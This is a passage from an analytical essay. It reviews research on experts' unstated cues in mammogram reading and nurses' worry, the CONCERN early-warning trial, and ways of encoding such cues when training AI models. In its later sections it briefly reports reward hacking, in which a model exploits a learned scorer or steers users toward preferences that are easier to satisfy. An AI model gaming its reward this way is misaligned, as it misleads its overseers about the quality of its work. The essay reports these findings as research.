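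To identify the cue, Evans and colleagues altered the images to remove one candidate after another. A woman's two breasts usually look roughly alike, so a mismatch might be the warning sign. The researchers paired breasts from different women, which made every pair mismatched. The radiologists' d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.66, and to 0.40 in another version, but stayed above chance. When they saw only one breast, and so couldn't judge symmetry, their d′ was 1.16. Symmetry may help radiologists, but they can perform above chance without it.

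The lesion was another candidate. Radiologists still performed above chance (0.59) when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They also did so with lesion-free patches of tissue covering about an eighth of a breast, with a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. Eight independent signals of this strength would combine to give a d′ of roughly 1, about what radiologists achieved with the whole image, so the signal seems to be spread throughout the tissue. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, also studied earlier mammograms from women who were diagnosed only at a later screening. The 23 radiologists rated these mammograms as more abnormal than chance would predict, even when they showed no visible signs of cancer.

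Dense breasts carry a higher risk of cancer, so the radiologists might have been judging density. Two other radiologists rated the breast density in the images, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the ratings of abnormality. Evans and colleagues conclude that density is probably not the cue. But the evidence against density is weaker than the evidence against symmetry. The two density raters agreed only moderately with each other, which would make any real correlation look smaller. Density alone could also have produced scores about as good as those for the healthy breasts.

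The last alteration removed either the fine detail or the coarse patterns from the images. Without fine detail, d′ dropped from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing the coarse patterns made little difference. This narrows the search to something in the fine texture of the tissue, but that description is still far too vague to teach or program.

### Do they really not know where it is?

In these experiments the radiologists also had to click where they thought the abnormality was, and they did no better than chance. This seemed to show that they could detect a cancer without locating it. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) doubted this in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. They showed 12 experienced readers images of a single breast for either a quarter of a second or a full second. A random click would have landed on the mass 4.4 percent of the time. After a quarter of a second, readers who had correctly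 reported a mass clicked on it about 35 percent of the time in fatty breasts, where masses are easy to see, and about 11 percent of the time in dense ones.

Many of the misses were close. Allowing a margin around each mass raised the figure for dense breasts to 20 percent, against 9 percent by chance. Other clicks landed on normal features that looked suspicious. Some correct detections must have been lucky guesses, and in dense breasts there was no sign that detections without a location were more common than guessing would produce.

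Carrigan and colleagues give good reason to think that radiologists often see roughly where a mass is. However, the masses in their study were larger on average, and half were obvious. Their explanation also doesn't cover the healthy breasts and lesion-free patches, where there was nothing to locate. Radiologists may well use both a glimpse of the lesion, when there is one, and some property of the surrounding tissue.

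That property would not fit easily into Horsey's account. Horsey thought it unlikely that anyone could classify such complex images except by particular features, but nobody could circle this property on a picture as Carlson circled the bead.

### Looking for the signal by computer

Filtering the images more precisely has made the evidence less clear. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tested 34 radiologists with four filters, each of which removed more of the coarse patterns than the last. The second and fourth filters lowered overall performance. The first and third left it unchanged, but substantially improved performance on images taken years before a cancer appeared.

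Raat and Evans suggest that the signal lies in two separate bands of detail, with a mixture of signal and noise between them. They may be right, but each radiologist saw only two of the four filters, and as few as 13 saw a given filter, so some of the zigzag in the results could be chance. The strongest filter also reduced average d′ from 0.69 to 0.28, although Evans and colleagues had earlier removed even more of the coarse patterns with little effect. The two studies prepared and displayed their images differently, which may explain the conflicting results.

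Another approach is to predict the radiologists' impressions from measurements of the image. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) collected half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers who had been especially good at this task. They averaged the ratings and had a computer measure 130 properties of each image, such as the spread of its grey levels. Given one image from the quarter with the highest ratings and one from the quarter with the lowest, a model that used these properties would rank them correctly 79 percent of the time.

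The model also did well when the researchers trained and tested it only on women without cancer (82 percent), so it was predicting the radiologists' false alarms, which a model that only detected cancer could not do. But leaving out the middle half of the images made the task easier, and the researchers did not alter any of the properties to see whether the ratings changed. The most useful properties mainly describe how light and dark are distributed across the image, which could easily vary along with whatever the radiologists respond to. Like the weights in a lens model, they describe the judgments without showing how the radiologists make them.

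*What Makes up the Gist of Abnormality in Mammograms?*, a conference abstract, describes a step towards an alteration test. The researchers identified properties that distinguish normal from abnormal images and generated artificial mammograms that exaggerate those properties. They gave the artificial mammograms to a neural network trained to classify patches of mammograms. Showing them to radiologists for half a second would test whether the properties also affect human judgment.

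### Teaching a cue that nobody can name

Researchers can't repeat the chick-sexing experiment with mammograms because they have no cue to put on an instruction sheet. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) instead trained 15 novices over nine sessions, telling them after each image only whether it was normal or abnormal. Average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, which was not statistically significant, and fell back to 0.26 about a week later. Nine who had improved during training did show a significant gain on the final test, including on images without a lesion, but their gain also faded.

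A minute of instruction had helped the people looking at chicks far more. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits Horsey's view that practice helps most when people know what to attend to. Extra viewing time did not make up for the lack of training in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, where untrained people remained at chance even when they could look for as long as they liked.

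Raat and colleagues also tested a neural network trained to detect breast cancer. It did well on images with visible lesions but much worse on those with only the diffuse signal. This doesn't mean that a network trained on the diffuse signal would fail.

There may not be a single cue to find. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports that 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, viewing each for half a second each time. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Much of this disagreement is probably noise, which averaging over many radiologists removes. But if some radiologists respond to texture and others to density or a half-seen lesion, the average will describe a judgment that no individual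 makes. Testing one radiologist at a time, with many repetitions of the same altered images, would help distinguish noise from differences in the cues they use.

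## Do recovered cues improve decisions in practice?

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before they can say what has changed. Researchers have tried for more than thirty years to use this intuition, and a randomised trial covering about 60,000 hospital stays has tested one of the resulting systems.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method to interview neonatal intensive care nurses, and turned their answers into a guide to the early signs of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Some of the signs were not in the literature at the time, but they were not necessarily reliable. Validating them would also require recording how often they appear in babies who stay well.

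A similar study at Klein's company shows what such interviews produce. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a baby's bowel. Nursing textbooks listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. Any of the early signs may appear in a baby who turns out to be fine, so the nurses relied on combinations. Militello summarised their approach in three rules:

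1. If one or two early bowel signs appear, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, start to suspect the disease and look for more signs.
2. If two or more early bowel signs appear together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, tell a doctor or the charge nurse, so that feeding can stop while a doctor examines the baby.
3. If any late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, call a doctor immediately.

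These rules are almost precise enough to program and apply to a baby's chart. Two raters working separately agreed well on which cues a nurse had mentioned (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on what the nurse had done (0.50).

Militello asked each nurse for a correct suspicion, a false alarm and a missed case, which is better than collecting only successes. But the analysis sorted the cues by how worried the nurse was, not by whether the baby had the disease, so it doesn't show how often the rules would be right. It also found few differences between nurses with an average of ten years in neonatal care and those with two. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies, in which case the interviews recovered what any experienced nurse on the ward knows. That could help a newcomer a great deal, but it may leave out whatever makes the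 best nurses better than the rest.

### Thirty-seven reasons to worry

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which comes to the ward when a patient's vital signs cross set limits. Some hospitals also let nurses call the team simply because they are worried. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues reviewed 18 studies to find out what this worry consists of (*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, 2015). They extracted 170 terms, merged synonyms to leave 37 signs, and grouped these under ten indicators. Seven are changes in breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, and progress compared with what the nurse expected. The other three are the patient reporting feeling unwell, the nurse thinking the patient looks or behaves wrongly, and "knowing without a rationale".

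That last indicator came up in 11 of the 18 studies, all of which explored how nurses recognise deterioration. It never came up in the five that analysed actual calls to a response team, and neither did the patient's own feelings or the nurse's general impression. Perhaps nurses find a reason once they have to justify a call, or perhaps they give the reason most likely to bring a doctor. Either way, a developer who worked only from the call records would conclude that nurses worry about chest pain and low oxygen, and would learn much less about gut feelings than one who worked from interviews.

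Some of the worry can be explained. Several studies mention small changes in ordinary vital signs, such as a breathing rate slightly above yesterday's, which would not set off an alarm with fixed limits but which a computer could easily track. Other cues, such as "a look in the eyes", are much harder to write down.

The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score uses nine of the ten indicators, leaving out knowing without a rationale. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) reports studies finding that the score predicted unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths well. One of these studies, which did not include medical wards, concluded that the score improved on calling criteria based on vital signs alone. This is evidence that the nine indicators have predictive value together, but not that each one contributes to it.

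Zhao and colleagues are more critical of a newer scale, on which nurses mark nine signs as absent, present or very present. They point out that nobody has defined the difference between "present" and "very present", and that a change in skin colour is harder to see in patients with dark skin. An experienced nurse may adjust for this without thinking about it, but a written item that leaves out the adjustment will work worse for those patients.

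### Is a single number enough?

A hospital could also skip the signs and ask nurses how worried they are. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, tried this on four wards of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and again whenever their view changed. A rating of 2 or more meant they thought the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift).

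On an average day, 0.15 percent of patients needed a transfer to intensive care. This rose to 2.6 percent after a rating of 3 or 4, a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and to 5.8 percent after a rating of 4, a ratio of 40.4. (The paper's discussion section gives the larger ratio for ratings of 3 or more, but the results show it is for a rating of 4.) High ratings are strong signals, but transfers are so rare that the great majority of patients with high ratings stayed on the ward. Given one period that led to a transfer and one that did not, the rating would rank them correctly at least 92 percent of the time.

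However, nurses called a doctor or other clinician in 97 or 98 percent of the cases in which they raised a rating to 3 or 4, and some of those calls probably led to the transfer. This is a more benign form of the typhoid doctor's problem, in which a judgment helps bring about the event that confirms it.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues therefore also had three reviewers examine the 492 occasions on which nurses had flagged a possible deterioration. The reviewers did not know the ratings and had been told that some of the cases were controls. They confirmed 380 (77 percent) by majority vote. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68 percent of the time and the others 79 percent, which suggests that part of the skill comes with practice. But the reviewers could read the whole medical record, including what happened after each flag, so hindsight may have raised the confirmation rate.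 They also didn't review patients the nurses hadn't flagged, so the number of missed deteriorations is unknown, except for those that ended in an emergency call or a transfer.

The nurses' unexplained ratings already carry a lot of information, and for prediction alone it may not matter much whether anyone can identify the cues behind them. But the nurses could also see the vital signs, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say their design can't separate intuition from ordinary analysis. They note that most published warning scores do worse, but those scores were tested on other patients, and the Mayo study had only 76 transfers to predict. A rating also doesn't identify anything for a machine to look for, so a system that uses it still needs a nurse to supply the number.

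### Reading worry from the chart

Ratings and checklists take time to fill in. A team led by Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato avoided this by inferring nurses' concern from records the nurses were already keeping. Their system is called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). It is based on the idea that a worried nurse checks a patient more often than the rules require, and at odd hours.

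The second version, described in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021), counts 15 kinds of event over the previous 12 hours, such as a blood pressure measurement, a comment attached to a heart rate, a dose of an as-needed drug, or a scheduled drug that the nurse withheld. It counts events at usual and unusual times separately. For measurements, it uses when someone took a reading but not the value. It also searches nursing notes for 21 topics, including chest pain and "general concern", so it uses some of what nurses write as well as when they write it.

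The team needed nurses to explain the patterns. For example, comments on oxygen levels were a strong signal even when the levels were normal. Nurses explained that they write such a comment when they have had to keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading steady, which means the patient is getting worse even though the reading looks reassuring. This cue has been fully recovered, because somebody can now state it and put it into a system that tracks the oxygen supply directly. Most of the model's other features show only that a nurse was paying attention.

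Rossetti and colleagues found that a high CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high score on two standard vital-sign systems was about an event 6 hours away. They often describe this as predicting deterioration 42 hours earlier than other warning systems, but it doesn't mean that CONCERN raises the alarm 42 hours earlier for a typical patient. The events included rapid response calls and intensive care transfers, which worried nurses can set in motion, so part of the lead may be the time it takes a nurse to get a doctor to act.

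### The CONCERN trial

Predicting deterioration accurately doesn't always help prevent it. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) reports that automatic alerts identified high-risk patients well: 10.4 percent of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest. But telling a nurse about the alert changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care.

CONCERN passes information in the other direction. The nurse usually already knows that something is wrong, and the system shows this to the doctors too. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested it in four hospitals from two health systems in the northeastern United States. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units, half to CONCERN and half to usual care, for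 a year at each site. In the CONCERN units, the system showed a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and updated it hourly. Staff could click the icon to see what the score was based on, but it never interrupted them. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
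|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

The headline figure of a 35.6 percent lower risk of death comes from the unrounded ratio for deaths, 0.644. The researchers also report that stays were 11.2 percent shorter, but both their adjusted ratio and the averages in the table give 8.6 percent, or about 15 hours. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not clearly differ.

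NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reports death rates of 0.55 percent in the CONCERN group and 0.95 percent under usual care, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. That probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient died, and the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units while the CONCERN group had 9. The adjusted ratio allows for this difference. Applied to the usual-care death rate, it gives one death fewer for about every 300 patients, which would still be a remarkable result for an intervention that displays a coloured icon.

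The trial is strong evidence that the system as a whole helped. Why it helped is less clear, because the control units had no icon. A similar display based on vital signs, shown to the same doctors, might have had some of the same benefit. Measuring how much the nurses' behaviour contributed would require a trial comparing the two displays.

### Why more patients went to intensive care

CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, which comes from the university of one of the researchers, interprets the 24.9 percent rise in unanticipated transfers as timely escalation: doctors saw the warning and moved patients while there was still time to treat them. The fall in deaths fits this interpretation, although most hospital statistics would count the rise as a harm. The absolute difference was small. About 1.5 percent of patients in the CONCERN group had such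 a transfer as their first event, compared with 1.4 percent under usual care, although the adjusted gap is wider. Some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary, and each took up a scarce bed.

The trial's death count is also hard to interpret because the analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event. A patient who was transferred to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer, not a death. If CONCERN led doctors to transfer more patients who were going to die anyway, the death count would fall even if nobody lived longer.

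Uncounted deaths among transferred patients can't easily explain the whole result. Based on the adjusted ratios, the CONCERN units had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than they would have had under usual care. For the fall in deaths to be entirely an artefact, nearly all the extra transferred patients would have to have died. A smaller distortion is possible, and comparing all deaths in the two groups, whatever happened to the patients first, could rule it out.

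Follow-up work on the same trial offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues studied 1,013 stays with an unanticipated transfer. Patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die and went home sooner, possibly because they reached the ICU earlier in their illness. But survival after transfer would also have improved if doctors in those units had started transferring patients who were less ill, even if the transfers helped no one. Randomisation doesn't rule out this explanation, because the system itself affects who gets transferred.

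Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page summarises another analysis, of 54 patients who later developed sepsis. Patients whom doctors moved soon after their score rose were more likely to survive, and all who waited more than 36 hours died. The 36-hour cut-off should not become a rule, because the analysis covered so few patients and the researchers found the cut-off in the same data.

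### Adding the vital signs

CONCERN mostly leaves out the values of vital signs, and standard warning scores leave out how nurses behave, so combining them is an obvious step. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this on records from intensive care units in 208 American hospitals. They compared three ways of predicting, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. The first was a standard score that adds up points for five vital signs, the second was a simple model of how often staff had recorded various observations in the previous day, and the third used both.

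The main measure of the models' performance was the F-measure, which is high only if a model catches many of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The vital signs scored 0.16, the recording frequencies 0.19 and the combination 0.25. The vital-sign score gave about seven false alarms for each correct one and the combined model about three, but both missed more than 70 percent of the patients who deteriorated.

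The combined model's gain over the vital-sign score may come partly from its weights, which Wan and colleagues fitted to their data. The vital-sign score uses fixed points and a fixed threshold that doctors chose long ago. A model with fitted weights for the same five vital signs would probably have done better than 0.16. The comparison with the frequency model is fairer because both models had fitted weights, and it shows that adding vital signs to nurses' behaviour improves prediction. It is less certain how much nurses' behaviour would add to a model that already used vital signs well.

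The same records show why the frequency of readings is an ambiguous cue. Staff recorded heart rate about 37 times in a day for patients who deteriorated and 25 times for the rest. Some of the difference presumably reflects a nurse's unease, but a doctor may have ordered closer checks, or hospital policy may require them for the sickest patients. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, adds that an extra set of readings may start with a family member fetching the nurse. It makes no difference to the patient who noticed, but such a model captures the concern of everyone around the bed, so its weights shouldn't be read as a description of nursing expertise.

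### What happens if nurses watch less

Unlike a model trained to recognise pallor from a camera, CONCERN could not keep working without nurses, because it does not observe the patient directly. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions. A hospital that cut its nursing staff because it had CONCERN would be removing the source of the warnings.

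The signal could also weaken in less obvious ways. Gleason points out that nurses may enter readings later when a shift gets busy, which tends to happen when patients are sickest. The model might therefore underestimate risk on a short-staffed ward. Monitors that send readings straight to the record will also reduce how many entries nurses make by hand. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to write more comments instead and plan to adapt the model, but they would have to retrain and retest it.

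Nurses may also change their behaviour once they know that the system monitors it. They could take an extra reading to turn an icon yellow, which might be good if a doctor has been ignoring them. They could also check less often when the icon is green, which would help keep it green. The trial lasted a year at each site, and any such effects evidently did not cancel the benefit in that time. They might still appear after several years, or in hospitals where staff trust the icon more than they trust each other.

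Hospitals differ in their charting habits too. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual framework for prediction models*, tested the approach on records from the same 208 hospitals and found that it generally carried over but performed worse than expected at some of them. They recommend that each hospital evaluate a model before adopting it. This evaluation matters more than usual for a system that uses behaviour as input, because a new charting policy can change the input overnight while the patients stay the same.

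### Teaching recovered knowledge to people

CONCERN uses expert behaviour without explaining it. The best evidence that explanations help comes from training courses built on cognitive task analysis. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) pooled studies comparing these courses with other training and found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations (Hedges's g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee on one of these courses would do better than about 81 percent of those who had other training.

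That is a large effect for any kind of teaching, but there were few studies, and small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Edwards and colleagues (2021) pooled trials in surgery and also found an advantage for training based on cognitive task analysis.

It is harder to tell which part of the courses improves trainees' performance. Surgeons leave out many steps when they teach in the usual way, so a course that only restored those steps would produce better trainees even without any subtle cues. A test of the cues themselves would need to give one group the full list of steps and another the same list plus the cues, with equal time for both.

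Even a perfect result of that kind would be only indirect evidence about AI models. Surgical trainees can fill the gaps in an instruction by practising with the instrument, which a model that reads only text or images can't do. On the other hand, people learn from a few dozen cases, so being told where to look helps them greatly, whereas a model trained on a million charts may have already found the cue and not need the instruction.

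In the tutoring experiments by Cho and colleagues, the three-step guidance seemed to work better than the interview framework for GPT-4o but not for novices. A developer can start with the cues that worked for human learners, but still has to test them on the model.

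## How can a recovered cue become a training target?

Suppose, as an invented example, that interviews with ward nurses suggest they start to worry when a patient becomes less alert. A developer wants to use this cue in a model that reads patients' charts and predicts who will need intensive care within 12 hours. The developer could do this in at least four ways, which differ in how strongly they push the model to use the cue and in how much harm a mistaken cue would do.

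The natural comparison is a model that learns from outcomes alone. Let y be 1 if the patient went on to need intensive care and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability the model predicted. The usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_answer = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a patient who needed intensive care, a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 and a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.11. A developer who has only the nurses' verdicts can use those in place of y, but the model will also learn the nurses' mistakes.

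### One cue, four encodings

The simplest option is to make alertness an input. A nurse records c = 1 if the patient is less alert than before, and the model calculates p from the chart and c together. The loss stays the same, so training rewards the model for using c only as far as c improves its predictions. With plenty of data, a useless cue ends up with almost no influence, so this is the safest option when a cue is doubtful. But nurses have to assess every patient's alertness for as long as the hospital uses the model.

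Alertness can also be an intermediate label. The model first estimates, perhaps from the nursing notes, how likely it is that the patient has become less alert, and then uses that estimate to reach its answer. Machine-learning researchers call this a concept bottleneck. One common version has a loss with two parts:

L = L_answer + λ L_concept

L_concept is the same formula as before, with c in place of y and the alertness estimate in place of p. The number λ sets how much the concept loss counts toward the total. If the patient was less alert and the model gave that a probability of 0.8, the concept loss is 0.22. With an answer loss of 0.51 and λ = 0.5, the total is 0.62. Setting λ to 0 trains the model on outcomes alone, while a very large λ produces a good alertness detector whether or not alertness predicts the outcome. Nurses have to label alertness only in the training data.

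A strict bottleneck with alertness as its only concept would discard breathing, blood pressure and everything else. The developer therefore needs either a fairly complete list of concepts or a model that also uses the rest of the chart, in which case its answer may not depend on its alertness estimate. Complete lists are possible in some fields. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, trained a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays by first predicting features such as bone spurs. It was about as accurate as a model trained only on the grades, and it improved when the researchers replaced its predicted features with the correct ones.

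The third option is to write the cue into a reasoning trace, such as: "At 8 a.m. she was chatting. At noon she answers only when prompted, and she is breathing faster. She will probably need intensive care." The developer fine-tunes a language model to reproduce traces like this, with a loss that adds up over the words w₁, w₂ and so on:

L_trace = −Σ log p(wᵢ | chart, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Every word counts equally in training, and the verdict is only a few words long, so the model mostly learns to reproduce the expert's account. It learns that account just as thoroughly when the account is false.

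Finally, the developer can train a process reward model, which is a second model that scores the steps of the first one's reasoning. People label steps as right or wrong, and the scorer learns to predict the labels using the same kind of loss as above. The main model then writes many traces, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A simple reward is

R = R_answer + λ × (average score of the steps)

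| Encoding | What training rewards | Who assesses alertness in use | If the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Right answers | A nurse | With enough data, the model largely ignores it |
| Intermediate label | Right answers and right alertness labels | The model | The model learns a useless label, and a strict bottleneck makes its answers worse |
| Step in a trace | Reproducing the expert's words | The model | The model repeats it |
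| Scored step | Right answers and high-scoring steps | The model | The model repeats it whenever the scorer gives credit for it |

### When outcomes or verdicts are enough

Outcome supervision takes little labeling and often works. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) suggests using it wherever success can be measured reliably and completely. Mathematics and programming often qualify, because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits such automatic checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning. It also notes that developers have to fall back on learned judges for creative writing or open-ended questions, and that these judges' scores are only a proxy for what people want.

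A model trained on a million charts may find the cue by itself, but a hospital's outcomes can mislead it because staff act on what they notice. Suppose 100 patients become less alert and 30 of them would have needed intensive care, but nurses notice and treat 25 of those in time to prevent it. Only five of the 100 then need intensive care. If that is also the rate among other patients, a model trained on outcomes learns that alertness doesn't matter. This would be harmless while nurses kept watching for reduced alertness, but dangerous if the hospital relied on the model instead.

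The nurses' verdicts would avoid this particular problem, since the nurses were worried at the time. So verdicts may be enough if there are many of them, the nurses are usually right, and the chart contains whatever they reacted to. The recovered cue is most likely to help when there are few cases, or when conditions will change so that shortcuts a model could learn from the labels stop working.

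Outcome training can also reward a model for bringing about the result it is scored on. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that raises user satisfaction by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The typhoid doctor accidentally made his own predictions come true. A supervisor who judged each of his actions could have marked him down for not washing his hands, however accurate his predictions were.

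### Process supervision in mathematics

Most of the evidence on process supervision comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a mistake in its reasoning. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

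| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, plus an outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus an outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus a process-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the last three rows, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and the scorer helped choose among them. Human-written reasoning took hundreds of words or word fragments per problem, compared with one to four for an answer. It hardly improved the final answers, but it did make the model's reasoning sounder. The extra effort would therefore be worthwhile for a developer who wants to show the working to a pupil, though not for one who cares only about the answer.

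The small gap between the two scorers is not reliable, because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 3.5 percent in the last row could be as low as 0.5 percent if both raters had to see the mistake, or as high as 6.5 percent if one was enough. These were word problems for children, so raters would presumably disagree at least as much about clinical judgment.

The outcome-trained scorer did well because its scores tracked the quality of the steps, although its training labels recorded only whether each solution ended in the right answer. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time and with its own training labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

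In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried harder problems with a stronger model and far more labels. Paid labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step can therefore give a solution a low score, as when steps scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 give a total of 0.26.

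The researchers then generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and took the one each scorer rated highest. The process-trained scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems and the outcome-trained scorer for 72.4 percent. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6 percent. The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, and process supervision again did better. It also did better on 234 new questions from science and mathematics exams, with 72.9 percent correct compared with 63.8 percent for outcome supervision.

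But Lightman and colleagues used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that wrote them. They found that step labels produce a better scorer, but didn't test what happens when a model is trained for weeks to get high scores from it.

### Why DeepSeek trained on outcomes

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Outside mathematics, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is right. A learned reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning well, and keeping the reward model up to date takes extra work.

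DeepSeek instead rewarded right answers and a set format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek scored answers with simple rules, by matching them or running code. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, so process rewards were evidently unnecessary for those. Reasoning traces were still useful, because a first version trained without any was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers then collected thousands of example traces in a more human style. They also used learned rewards in the last stage of training, which covered general tasks that no simple rule could score.

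Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a scorer without human labels. A language model reads a solution with each step marked right or wrong, and the probabilities it assigns to those marks indicate where the first mistake is most plausible. The scorer learns to predict that location. Using it as a reward raised one small model's accuracy in mathematics by 4 percentage points more than training on outcomes did. The model being trained still sometimes exploited the scorer, but less often and less severely than it exploited a scorer trained on correct labels.

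This method would be a poor way to teach a recovered cue, though, because its scores depend only on how plausible a language model already rates each step. If nurses know something about alertness that isn't in the model's training data, a step that mentions it may get no credit.

### A step that may never have happened

In mathematics, anyone can check the step "6 × 2 = 12" without asking what the writer was thinking. In a formal proof, a computer can check each step, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using the proof checker Lean to label steps on a large scale. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on process reward models has stayed concentrated in areas like these, where logic determines whether a step is right.

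A step reconstructed from a half-second judgment is different. "The nurse noticed that the patient was less alert and concluded that she was in danger" contains three claims:

- The patient was less alert. A second nurse or a video could confirm this.
- Patients who become less alert are in more danger. Hospital records could confirm this, with some care about treatment.
- The nurse reacted to the change in alertness. There may be no way to confirm this for a single decision, and no such step may have occurred. The nurse may have recognised a sick patient all at once and thought of alertness only when somebody asked.

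A process reward model can learn from labels for the first two claims. People who label the third are really judging whether the story is plausible. The developer can build a useful model without the third claim, but should then describe it as a model that checks alertness, not one that reasons like the nurse, because it may lack whatever the nurse used.

Writing a judgment out as a trace also gives it an order. Labelling the first wrong step makes sense in a proof, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but a nurse who takes in skin colour, breathing and alertness together has no first step to label. Slower decisions fit the format better, although experts often revise them. The fire commander who sent his crew to put out the laundry chute fire changed his plan when he learned the fire had already spread. A scorer that stops at the first mistake would give him no credit for that change.

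*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for revision by estimating the probability that each step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs unsound reasoning. If the reasoning is sound with probability 0.9 and the next step has a 0.2 chance of breaking it and a 0.5 chance of repairing it, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. The scorer can learn from final answers as well as step labels, because the probability that the reasoning is sound after the last step should match whether the answer was right. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, this method beat a widely used process reward model by 2.1 percent on average.

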